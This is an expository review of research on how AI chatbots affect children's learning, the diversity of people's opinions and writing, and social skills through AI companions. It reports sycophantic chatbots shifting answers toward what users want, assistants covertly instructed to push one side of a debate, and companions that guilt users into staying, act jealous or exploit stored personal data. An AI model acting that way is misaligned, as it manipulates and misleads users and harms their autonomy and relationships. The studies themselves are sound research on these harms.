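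Children are a harder case than adults because they need some skills to learn others. Liu, Christian and colleagues accept that adults could leave fractions to a machine, but point out that a child needs them for algebra. If a chatbot did the algebra too, the child would need it for every later step. Someone would still have to decide which problem is worth solving and whether the solution answers it, and it is hard to see how she could do that in a subject where she has never solved anything herself. She would also have lost the chance to find out whether she liked the subject. How much of each skill a child needs is an open question, though it is surely less for long division than for reading.

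Someone who relies on a tool also needs to be able to notice when something has gone wrong. Even as chatbots make fewer mistakes, users can still make their own. Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot to calculate a dose and types 50 milligrams per kilogram instead of 5. The chatbot may multiply perfectly, but if she has a feel for the numbers, she will see that the dose is ten times too big. Otto needs this kind of check less, because he wrote the notebook himself and believed each entry when he wrote it. Clark and Chalmers thought this might matter for whether its contents count as his beliefs. A student, however, has never examined most of what her chatbot tells her, and the experiments on sycophancy showed that its answers can shift with what she appears to want.

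The tool may also be unavailable when the learner needs it. Otto's notebook belongs to him, whereas a company can raise the price of a chatbot, change it or withdraw it. Exams and job interviews may forbid it. For most skills this is an inconvenience, but it is more serious for skills that people need suddenly and can't relearn on the spot. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, which found signs that the doctors' own skills had declined after they began to use AI routinely. The study was observational, so something else may explain the result, but a real decline would matter to patients whose doctor has to work without AI.

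## Do AI systems make people's opinions more alike, and is that a harm?

The trials of AI tutors scored each pupil separately, so they could not show whether pupils who use the same chatbot end up thinking alike. A class could do well in every exam even if all its pupils made the same argument in their essays.

AI could make what people think and write more alike in several ways. A model that favours one side of a debate may pull its users towards that side. Even a model that favours neither side may give thousands of people the same idea for a story or the same opening for an email. Companies also train new models on recent human writing, so a model may pick up opinions that an earlier model helped to spread, and spread them further. Sycophancy has the opposite effect, because a chatbot that agrees with everyone tends to keep their opinions different.

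### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest, split into two groups, had an assistant running on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue their sentences. Without telling the participants, the researchers had instructed the assistant to argue to one group that social media is good for society and to the other that it is bad.

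People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue for the side the assistant favoured. Some of this was convenience, since the effect was largest among those who finished fastest. But their answers to a later survey shifted too. Of those whose assistant favoured social media, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. Few people noticed the slant, and only 10% of those who already agreed with it found the suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who didn't.

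*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026) reports two later preregistered experiments by some of the same researchers, with 2,582 people in total, on topics such as the death penalty and fracking. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's, and warning people about its bias made no difference. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the shift was almost half a point on a five-point scale, and that it also appeared in people who accepted none of the suggestions.

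Cornell's press release, *AI assistants can sway writers’ attitudes, even when they’re watching for bias* (2026), reports that people's opinions shifted less when they read a list of AI-written arguments than when they got AI suggestions as they typed. The arguments alone therefore don't explain the influence. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of 19 interviews and 1,291 writing sessions, offers a likely reason. Writers often read the suggestions before they had worked out what they thought, then built on what the AI proposed. They still felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

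The researchers in these experiments made the assistants one-sided on purpose and asked participants for their opinions soon after they wrote. A shift in the average opinion doesn't by itself make people more alike. If three people rate a policy 1, 2 and 3 out of 5, and an assistant moves each of them up by one point, they disagree as much as before. They become more alike only if the people furthest from the assistant's opinion move furthest, for example to 3, 3.5 and 4. If half the country used an assistant that leaned left and the other half used one that leaned right, the same influence could move their opinions further apart.

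### What ordinary chatbots do to the spread of opinion

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) measured the spread of people's opinions directly. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six popular models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which had no instructions to persuade anyone. About three-quarters of the participants discussed policies on subjects such as tax, voting and energy, and the rest talked about travel.

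Of the people who discussed policy, 44% said the conversation had changed their views, but their opinions did not become more alike. The standard deviation of their opinions, measured on a scale from 0 to 10, rose by about 0.1, which was not significantly more than in the travel group (p = .07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans hardly changed.

Hewitt and colleagues compared these results with *deliberative polls*, in which a random sample of citizens read balanced material, question experts and discuss the issues in small groups. The chatbots tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the polls had, which is some evidence that their influence was reasonable. But unlike the polls, the chatbots did not bring opponents closer together.

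In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, AI advice did bring people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Most of the decisions participants faced were unfamiliar, such as how to split money with a stranger, and few people have party loyalties that bear on them. The amount of convergence did not differ significantly between questions with a correct answer and questions of preference, or between moral and non-moral questions. So the effect probably did not come only from AI correcting people's mistakes.

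### How researchers measure similarity

For longer texts, researchers usually use *embeddings*. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar content get similar lists. The usual measure of how close two lists a and b are is their *cosine similarity*:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. A simple embedding might have only two numbers, one for how much a story is about the sea and one for how much it is about family. Stories at (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so their similarity is (12 + 12) ÷ 25, or 0.96. A story purely about the sea and one purely about family would have a similarity of 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, most of which have no such simple meaning.

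Two writers can disagree and still get a high similarity score. "Schools should require uniforms because they reduce bullying" and "Schools shouldn't require uniforms, because they don't reduce bullying" would probably score as very similar, because they have the same subject and nearly the same words. Two people who agree about uniforms could score low if one writes about bullying and the other about the cost of clothes.

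The similarity score also needs a sensible comparison. Jiang and colleagues (2025) called language models an "Artificial Hivemind", partly because pairs of answers to the same request often scored above 0.8, even when the answers came from different models. They compared these scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which are typically about 0.1. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and 20 to 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8.

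This criticism doesn't account for all of the similarity. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. But neither team made the same request of people, who might also often compare time to a river.

### Better stories that are more alike

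The best-known experiment on AI and variety, Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024), had 293 people write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one starting idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Those by writers who could get five ideas scored about 8% higher for novelty than those by writers who worked alone, and 9% higher for usefulness, which included whether a publisher might develop the story into a book. The least creative writers gained most.

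The stories were also more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, the similarity between a story and the average of the others in its group rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points. This is a larger change than it sounds, because the scores of the unaided stories covered a range of only about 8 points. Raters could find each story more novel even though the collection was less varied, because each rater read only six stories.

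People's ideas may stay more alike after they stop using an AI system, even when the improvement in quality disappears. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, gave 61 students creative tasks every day for a week, and about half of them used ChatGPT on the middle five days. The ChatGPT users had better ideas on those days, but their advantage had gone by the seventh day, when everyone worked without it. A month later, their ideas were still more alike than the other students', with an average similarity of 0.39 compared with 0.33. Before the experiment, the two groups had been almost equal on this measure.

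That follow-up was a single task, thinking of uses for a sponge, so it is weak evidence of a lasting change. But *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) also found that people who had received strategies from a language model produced less varied ideas after the help stopped.

### Writing that becomes more Western

If AI makes people's writing more alike, some groups may have to change more than others. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports an experiment with 60 people from India and 58 from the United States. They wrote short pieces about a favourite food, a festival and a public figure, and an email asking for time off. Some wrote with autocomplete from GPT-4o, which tended to suggest pizza for the food and Christmas for the festival.

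The average similarity between an Indian and an American text was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. Indian writers moved towards the Americans' natural style more than the Americans moved towards theirs, though both effects were small. The researchers also trained a simple program to guess which country a writer came from. It was right 91% of the time on texts written without AI and 84% on texts written with it. On the emails alone, which had no festivals or dishes to reveal the writer's country, its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%, where random guessing would give about 50%.

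One Indian participant without AI described praying to the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps at Diwali. Another, with AI, described family gatherings and "a time filled with happiness and warmth", which could describe almost any festival.

The rise from 0.48 to 0.54 is less certain than the statistical test suggests, because the test treats 6,960 pairs of texts as independent observations although they came from only 118 people. The AI also helped both groups write about a third faster, and many people would happily accept a bland email to save that time, though a bland account of their own festival seems a greater loss.

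### Similar wording, different ideas

Computer code makes it easier to separate wording from ideas, because two programs can use different names and layouts to carry out the same method. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied 61,565 programs submitted to Kaggle, a website where programmers compete to solve the same data problem. He measured similarity in text and in approach separately. After ChatGPT came out, the programs' text grew more alike, but he found no significant change in how similar their approaches were.

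The clearest sign of AI's influence was a trivial change in the arbitrary number, called a *seed*, that programmers often choose so that they can repeat a program's random choices exactly. Many choose 42, a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among programs that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT came out to 92% in May 2026.

Burtch suggests that programmers are telling the AI which method to use but leaving it to choose details like the seed. The details then become more alike, while the methods stay varied. By the same reasoning, asking a chatbot to polish their own arguments should make pupils' sentences more alike, while asking it what to argue should make their arguments more alike.

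*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) disagrees, describing homogenisation as "not a surface-level phenomenon, but a structural property of current LLMs". One of its arguments is that models from different companies produce similar text. But people can edit or reject that text, so similar models don't necessarily lead to similar finished work. Kaggle may be an unusually favourable case, though, because competing for places on a leaderboard gives contestants a good reason to try something different, whereas pupils rarely get marks for disagreeing with their classmates.

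### When AI adds variety

AI can also make people's ideas more varied. Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, showed more than 800 people ideas from ChatGPT or earlier participants, then asked them for an idea of their own. As a group, people who saw many AI ideas produced more varied ideas than people who saw none, though their individual ideas were no more creative. The variety possibly increased because the AI's ideas differed from the ones people had been copying from each other.

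In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, the writers all got their ideas from the same model, prompted in much the same way. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated it with 300 plots written by AI in ten different personas, and found that this could offset the loss of variety. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by people who had one general assistant with essays by people who had two assistants in different roles, and found that having two preserved more variety of ideas. These remedies are easy to apply, but somebody has to choose them, and a user who sees only her own essay can't tell that she needs one.

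### Could a false belief become locked in?

In the experiments so far, the model stays the same while people change. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) considers what happens if the model keeps learning from its users. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she half believes a certain diet cures headaches. The company trains its next model on conversations like hers, and the new model is slightly more likely to endorse the diet. When she asks again, she takes its answer as a second opinion, although it partly reflects her own. She grows more confident, the next model learns from that too, and the cycle repeats.

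Qiu and colleagues show that, in their mathematical model, users settle on a false belief if:

number of users × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Here λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means taking the other's belief as seriously as one's own. With 100 users and both weights at 0.05, the product is 0.25, and everyone eventually learns the truth. With both weights at 0.2, the product is 4. Confidence in the recycled opinion multiplies from round to round, while new evidence only adds to what people know, so the evidence never outweighs an early mistake.

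With ChatGPT's roughly one billion users, the formula makes lock-in certain only if the weight the AI gives each user doesn't shrink as the number of users grows. If the AI averaged its 100 users, each would get a weight of 1/100, and the product would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to fall as a group grows, and that fact-checking also works against lock-in.

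In a simulation with 100 artificial users, nearly all of them ended up with the same extreme opinion on each of the four topics tested. However, every user was a copy of the same small language model, which may be easier to sway than a person.

They also studied 837,989 real conversations with ChatGPT over a year, tracking how varied users' messages were when they touched on morality, politics or religion. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. The trend in variety turned downwards at each of the three model updates they could test, which fits the hypothesis. They aren't sure why this happened, and people's messages to a chatbot are only a rough guide to their beliefs.

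The evidence is better for one half of the feedback loop, in which people pick up a model's bias. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad. They changed their answer 33% of the time when a biased AI's answer differed from theirs, and 0.3% of the time when it matched.

### When each person is more accurate and the group is less

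Even if AI makes everyone's beliefs more accurate, it can make the group's judgement worse. Suppose two engineers estimate how many homes a flood would reach, and the council plans for the average of their estimates. The true number is 100. One engineer says 80 and the other 120, so the average is exactly right. Then both consult the same AI and change their estimates to 110. Each engineer's error falls from 20 homes to 10, but the error in the average rises from zero to 10.

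This follows from an identity that holds for any set of numerical guesses:

group's squared error = average individual squared error − diversity

The group's error is the difference between its average guess and the truth, and diversity is the average squared difference between each guess and the group's average. The average of the individual squared errors equals the group's squared error plus diversity. This is because each person's error is the group's error plus the difference between that person's guess and the group's average. When we square these sums and average them, the terms that multiply the two parts together cancel out, because differences from an average always add up to zero.

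| Situation | Guesses | Average individual squared error | Diversity | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on opposite sides, no AI | 80 and 120 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Errors on the same side, no AI | 120 and 140 | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Both use the same AI | 110 and 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Each uses a different AI | 90 and 110 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The identity doesn't imply that variety is always worth keeping. If the engineers had said 120 and 140, the same AI would have cut the group's squared error from 900 to 100. AI makes the group's estimate worse only when diversity falls by more than the average individual squared error does. That is most likely when people's mistakes were cancelling out before they used the AI. If everyone has read the same misleading article, their mistakes probably don't cancel, and an accurate AI will help.

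In the last row, two AIs with opposite errors leave the group exactly right. Real models' errors may not cancel out like this. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference in how the six models they tested affected people's views, so using products from several companies might not add much variety.

*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) reports that people who could follow an AI bot in a small network moved closer to the truth. After the bot was gone, they also chose to follow people with more accurate beliefs. This benefits those people, but the identity shows why researchers should also report the accuracy of the group's average. The identity doesn't apply to questions of taste or value, because they have no true number against which to measure error.

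### Who is harmed if everyone gains?

Doshi and Hauser compare their result to a *social dilemma*, in which each person gains from a choice that leaves the group worse off if everyone makes it. Chess may be another example. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes Riedl and Bogert's (2024) study of 52,000 players, in which AI feedback improved their play but made their openings more alike. It is hard to name anyone this harms, except perhaps spectators who find the games less interesting.

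In other cases, it is easier to identify who might be harmed. Suppose two laboratories are trying to cure a disease using different approaches, each with a 60% chance of working. If the two chances are independent, there is an 84% chance that at least one will work. Now suppose both laboratories follow an AI's recommendation to use the same approach, which has a 70% chance of working. Each laboratory is more likely to succeed, but the chance that anyone finds a cure falls from 84% to 70%, which may harm patients.

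So a collective epistemic harm can fall on anyone who depends on the group's judgement, such as patients, voters, or the residents who trusted the council's flood plan, even if the people whose beliefs changed are not harmed. This fits the counterfactual account of harm if the baseline is a world in which fewer people use the same AI. If the baseline is a world in which just one person stops using it, the harm can disappear, because one writer among a million who gives up ChatGPT makes almost no difference to the variety of stories available to readers. A school system's decision to buy the same tutor for every pupil may make a large difference.

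The gains may also be uneven. In the experiment with Indian and American writers, the Indian writers accepted more suggestions but had to rewrite them more often and saved less effort with each one. If that is typical, the people whose style changes most may also benefit least.

### What a learner could lose

Adults who start using AI have usually met many opinions already, while children are still meeting them. The philosopher William James called a belief a "live" option if a person can imagine holding it. For a girl deciding whether it is wrong to eat meat, vegetarianism may become live when she meets a cheerful vegetarian, and farming when her uncle shows her his cows. If her teacher, her classmates and the websites she reads all get their arguments from the same model, she may meet fewer live options. She may also mistake their agreement for independent support when they are all repeating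 one source.

This would set back her epistemic autonomy even if the common opinion were correct, because she would have fewer reasons to test it and less practice at doing so. This concern overlaps with the argument that children deserve an open future, but it is about what she can believe rather than what she can become. Teachers might not notice the problem. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out that marking essays for quality alone can't reveal how similar they have become.

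An obvious reply is that schools, textbooks and the media have always standardised what children think. A national curriculum does this deliberately and with good reason, since people who share some knowledge can talk to each other more easily. If this is harmless, it seems unfair to object when a chatbot does the same.

The reply is right that we shouldn't compare chatbots with a world of perfectly independent young thinkers, because their effect depends on what they replace. If a girl had only one textbook, a chatbot that can explain Buddhist, utilitarian and farming views on eating meat would give her more to choose from. If it replaced arguments with her uncle and her friends, it might leave her with less. But a chatbot's slant is harder to notice and challenge than a textbook's, because parents and journalists can all read the same textbook, whereas the chatbot's slant is spread over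 millions of private conversations. Unlike a textbook, a chatbot can also suggest the next sentence while a pupil is still working out what she thinks.

Others reply that agreement is good when people agree on the truth. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that after a conversation with an AI, people's belief in a conspiracy theory they had endorsed fell from 80.5 to 65.9 out of 100, compared with a fall of 1.4 points in a control group. Of those who started above the midpoint, 23% ended below it. It would be unreasonable to call this a harm just because it made people's opinions about conspiracy theories less varied.

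This reply seems correct for settled facts. It doesn't cover questions that experts still dispute, or questions about how to live, where people may agree only because they asked the same model. How people come to agree matters even for facts. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that someone who never hears the case against a true opinion holds it as a prejudice. A pupil who believes the moon landings happened only because she read it in every source she uses is right, but she may have no answer the first time someone denies it in a slick video.

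## Do AI companions change how people learn to deal with one another?

People learn to get on with each other partly by causing offence, misreading each other and putting things right. Someone who confides mostly in an agreeable AI companion may get less practice at this, or may start to find other people hard work by comparison.

### How friction could teach social skills

Suppose a 13-year-old girl teases a friend about her haircut, expecting a laugh. The friend goes quiet and eats lunch with someone else. The girl realises the joke hurt, apologises the next day, and thinks harder before making another. Neugnot-Cerioli argues that surprises like this are one way teenagers learn to revise their assumptions and repair friendships.

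A standard model of learning from feedback describes the change in the girl's expectations:

new expectation = old expectation + weight × (what happened − old expectation)

Suppose she thought her friend was 80% likely to laugh. The friend didn't laugh, which counts as 0%, so with a weight of 0.25 her expectation falls to 60%. If she had tried the joke on a companion that plays along with everything, her expectation would have risen to 85%, and to about 95% after five such responses, even though the joke upsets people.

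But this matters only if she expects people to react as the companion does. Children who grow up with a patient dog don't usually expect the same patience from their classmates. A companion that talks like a friend may be harder to think of as different from people, but the biggest uncertainty in the argument is how far users apply what they learn from it to people.

A companion could also affect a user by taking up her time. She loses practice in dealing with people if she spends an hour with it instead of calling a friend to make up after a quarrel, but not if she would otherwise have watched videos. If companions displace practice, their users should spend less time with other people. Users whose expectations of others have risen could instead see their friends as often as before and enjoy it less.

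Friction with other people doesn't always teach anything useful. A boy whose classmates mock him whenever he speaks may learn only to keep quiet. He could gain a lot from somewhere safer to practise speaking.

### Traits that could cause harm

Knox and colleagues describe 18 traits of AI companions that might harm people, and suggest how each would do so. These are mostly hypotheses for researchers to test. Ten of the traits relate fairly directly to how users treat other people.

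| Trait of the companion | Proposed effect on the user |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gets used to deference and becomes less tolerant of disagreement |
| Unconditional amiability: stays warm whatever the user does, even when correcting mistakes | Misses the friction that would prompt a change in behaviour |
| High attachment anxiety: acts needy or jealous | Sees friends less to avoid upsetting the companion, and may learn unhealthy ways of relating |
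| Tolerance of abuse | Practises harsh ways of speaking that may carry over to people |
| Tolerance of subordination | Gets used to being in charge and finds it harder to negotiate with equals |
| User-editable state: the user can reset the companion to an earlier version | Erases quarrels instead of learning to repair them |
| High capacity for emotional dissonance: can show warmth that matches nothing underneath | Learns a misleading picture of how people's feelings and behaviour fit together |
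| Limited ability to talk with groups | Uses the companion alone, at the expense of time in company |
| No natural endpoint | Feels too guilty to end the relationship, which may crowd out others |
| Ability to offer healthier relationships than people can | Comes to see human relationships as inferior or too much trouble |

The other eight traits mostly pose different risks to users. A company can withdraw a companion, which may leave its users grieving, or release a better one, which may teach them to think of partners as disposable. A companion that talks to thousands of people at once may make a user feel betrayed, and its speed and exact memory may make the relationship feel unequal. Criminals could copy a companion and threaten to torture the copy. A persuasive companion could exploit what it has stored about the user, and one that seems to suffer could lead people to protect it in ways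 that harm themselves.

Some of these effects would be opposites. A companion that puts up with anything might make its user more demanding, while a jealous one might make him too accommodating. The last trait in the table is hard to classify as harmful. If a companion gave a man a better relationship than any person would, his preference for it might not leave him worse off overall, though it could still harm the friends he stopped seeing.

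### Three weeks with an agreeable AI

The best evidence on whether companions raise expectations comes from *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 American adults. The researchers instructed a sycophantic version of GPT-4o to support the user's views. For a neutral version, they had a model remove anything validating from each reply.

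The researchers first asked 228 people what they would want from a conversation about a personal problem. People cared much more about getting understanding and care from someone close to them than from an AI (a difference of 0.77 standard deviations), and more about getting validation (0.64). They had no significant preference about who gave them practical advice. Another 391 people then discussed a problem of their own with either the sycophantic AI or the neutral one. The sycophantic AI got higher ratings for care (0.54) and validation (0.73), which people say they mainly want from friends, but not for practical advice.

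In the next study, 592 people discussed a problem with one of the two versions of the AI, then thought about discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make this person understand (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26). These effects are small, and the study measured only what people expected. Participants did not go on to have the conversation, so the study doesn't show whether it would have been harder.

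In the longest study, which lasted three weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it about topics such as relationships and personal habits.

| Outcome | Sycophantic AI compared with neutral AI (standard deviations) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
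| Preference for close friends and family over the AI as a source of advice | 0.19 smaller | Yes |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 0.20 lower | Yes |
| Extent to which people felt better understood by other people than by the AI | 0.25 smaller | Yes |
| Feeling understood by other people | 0.08 lower | No |
| Time spent with other people | 0.03 lower | No |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 higher | No |
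| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 higher | No |

Average satisfaction with social life was 5.51 out of 7 with the sycophantic AI and 5.70 with the neutral one. People spent as much time with others as before, so the result fits higher expectations of other people better than lost practice in dealing with them, at least over three weeks.

Ibrahim and colleagues think satisfaction fell because the AI had come close to matching friends and family at making people feel understood. In their statistical analysis, the gap between the two accounted for 41% of the effect. But how understood each person felt wasn't randomly assigned, so the causal order could be different. Someone who had a bad week with his sister might feel less understood by people and less satisfied with his social life for that reason alone.

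The comparison is also between two AIs. It doesn't show that the sycophantic one left people less satisfied than they would have been with no AI, because the group without AI answered only the first and last surveys. The topics might also exaggerate the effect. The researchers chose situations in which the user was considering or had done something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because flattery could do the most damage there. But the AI kept no memory between conversations, and a commercial companion that remembered them might have a larger effect.

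In the *Science* experiments on quarrels, people were less willing to make amends after an agreeable reply than after a critical one. An additional study of 1,099 people found that a single conversation with a sycophantic AI, compared with a neutral one, didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Part of the difference in the *Science* experiments may have come from criticism making people more contrite, although the two sets of experiments didn't measure quite the same things.

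In the last of the five studies, 500 people tried all three kinds of AI without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, however, liked an extra-flattering AI slightly less than an ordinary one. This is probably because an ordinary chatbot already agrees with people a good deal, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had removed that agreement from their neutral version.

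### Why heavy users may be lonelier

In a four-week experiment, Fang and colleagues (2025) assigned people to different kinds of conversation with a chatbot, including personal, non-personal and open-ended ones. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on loneliness or dependence. However, Neugnot-Cerioli reports that people who spent more time per day with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it.

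Participants were randomly assigned a type of conversation but chose how long to talk. This *self-selection* makes the link between time spent talking and loneliness hard to interpret. Suppose lonely people start at 60 on a 100-point loneliness scale, talk to the chatbot for an hour a day, and drop to 55 because it comforts them. Less lonely people start at 40, talk for five minutes a day, and stay at 40. At the end, the heavy users are 15 points lonelier than the light users, even though the chatbot reduced their loneliness.

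Researchers can adjust for how lonely people were at the start of a study, but not for everything that happens during it. If a man's girlfriend leaves him in the second week, he will probably become lonelier and may also talk to the chatbot more. The chatbot could still be making some heavy users lonelier, but researchers can't tell that from hours of use.

A better test would randomly assign how much people use a companion, as researchers have done with social media. Knox and colleagues describe an experiment by Allcott and colleagues (2020), in which people who deactivated Facebook for four weeks reported greater well-being. In another, by Hunt and colleagues (2018), people who limited social media to 30 minutes a day became less lonely and depressed over three weeks. Using an AI companion less might not have the same effect, since people may lose a source of comfort as well as a distraction.

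The evidence that design affects attachment is better. In a four-week study, Kirk and colleagues (2025), cited by Neugnot-Cerioli, varied how relational an AI's replies were. People with the more relational versions showed increasing signs of attachment and came to see the AI as a companion instead of a tool. This isn't necessarily bad, since people also get attached to dogs and to characters in novels. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, users of the sycophantic AI finished with no better or worse emotional well-being than users of the neutral or challenging one.

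### Companions that discourage leaving

If a woman tells her companion that she is off to meet her sister, it may reply that it will be lonely without her, or that it was just about to tell her a secret. De Freitas and colleagues (2025), cited by Knox and colleagues, found that popular companions commonly respond to a goodbye in ways like these, and that some replies implied the user couldn't leave without permission.

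Users also report that companions act jealous. One person wrote on Reddit that a Replika companion had said several times that it would prefer the user not to date anyone else. Other users feel guilty about deleting a companion or leaving it idle. One Replika user knew the companion was a program but still worried about what would happen to it if the conversations stopped.

The replies to goodbyes show that companions put pressure on users to stay. They don't show whether the woman stays two minutes longer or misses dinner with her sister, and only missing dinner would affect her relationships much. To find out, researchers could randomly give some users a companion that wishes them a good evening when they leave, and compare how often they and the other users see their friends.

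Some users ask for a possessive companion. Character.AI has a character called "possessive boyfriend", and people may enjoy talking to him for the same reason others enjoy novels about possessive men, without wanting to live with one. But a teenager with no relationship experience may find it harder to tell which parts are fantasy.

Strong attachment makes users vulnerable when a product changes or closes. Some users mourned GPT-4o when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT's main interface. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that users of the companion app Soulmate suffered grief, anxiety and loss of sleep when it shut down. This distress is a harm in itself, but it doesn't show that the users had become worse at dealing with people.

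### Signs of emotional dependence in real conversations

Nguyen and colleagues looked for signs of dependence in conversations that adult users of Character.AI and Replika had donated to researchers. They define "emotional overreliance" as reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. A transcript can't show how people would cope without the AI, so they drew up a list of 14 behaviours to look for. They listed 35 harms separately, because someone can rely heavily on a companion without coming to harm.

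At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the 114 conversations, and at least one harm in 10.5%. The most frequent behaviour was sharing details of one's private life, and the most widespread was treating the AI as a real companion, for example by asking about its "life as a spy". Many companion app users would do both on their first evening of use, so the 63.2% figure doesn't mean that most users were over-reliant.

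The more worrying behaviours were much rarer. In five conversations, users claimed that only the AI could meet their needs, and in five they said they had no need to talk to other people. The annotators found compulsive returning once. Five conversations contained 61% of the messages that showed any of the 14 behaviours. One user told the AI, "Sometimes I feel like you don't care if I come around anymore."

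These figures could be too low or too high for companion users in general. People who are embarrassed by their conversations may be less willing to donate them. Among the 63 people whose records had usable dates, half had histories covering no more than a few hours, too little time to see a habit form. Nguyen and colleagues left out conversations that were purely role-play, since a user who writes jealous lines for a character may not be jealous. A transcript also can't show whether someone who says she doesn't need her friends has stopped seeing them.

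### Whom children ask about other people

Kim Astor, Gustaf Gredebäck and colleagues at Uppsala University tested whether children would rather ask a parent or ChatGPT. SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes the preregistered experiment, in which 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds each had 21 questions to ask. For each question, they chose between a parent, on the phone in a nearby room, and ChatGPT's voice mode on an iPad, and only the one they chose would answer.

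| Kind of question | Example | Times six-year-olds chose AI, out of 7 | Times eight-year-olds chose AI, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | How far away is the Moon? | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Other people | Why might someone keep looking at you without speaking? | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| The child's own life | What was my first word? | 2.2 | 1.4 |

The children were at least as likely to choose the AI for questions about other people as for questions about facts. But explaining a silent stare requires knowing who is staring and what happened at break time. A parent may remember last week's quarrel with the girl who stared, while a chatbot has only what the child tells it. The chatbot could have asked for more detail, but the researchers had instructed it not to ask follow-up questions.

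Most of the children (82%) said the AI could make mistakes, as did 94% of the eight-year-olds. One child said, "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me."

The experiment measured which source children chose, not how that choice affected their development. It did not test whether the AI's answers were worse than the parents', whether the children believed them, or how the children then behaved towards classmates. Each child had also chatted with the AI for about five minutes beforehand, so some may have picked it because it was new and fun. The children had to choose between the AI and a parent, whereas at home they can ask both.

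The same caution applies to what children say they trust. The Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (2026) reports that by age 7, children say they prefer smart devices to parents, teachers and friends as a source of facts. This is sensible for many facts. It would be more of a concern if children stopped asking people about things that people know better. Children of the Digital Age raises a similar concern in *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026), a commentary on the report *Artificial Intimacy* by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator. The commentary contrasts chatbots with the family discussions, schooling and friendships through which children have traditionally formed opinions.

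Most of what researchers know about AI toys comes from watching a few children. UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) describes eight children who played with AI toys at the University of Washington. They were curious at first but, as the title suggests, the toys' appeal did not last. A toy has to work well before a child can depend on it. Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, had 23 children aged 5 and 6 tell stories with a chatbot, a parent or both. They measured the children's brain activity and how human-like the children thought the chatbot was, but neither measure can show how a child will treat friends later.

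Brookings' *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* describes a family whose children named their AI toy Gremmy and put it to bed beside their stuffed animals. When its battery ran low, the toy told a five-year-old to find a charger, without suggesting that he ask an adult, and he began searching the house. One family's experience may not be typical, but it shows how a small design choice can leave a parent out of something a child would normally need help with.

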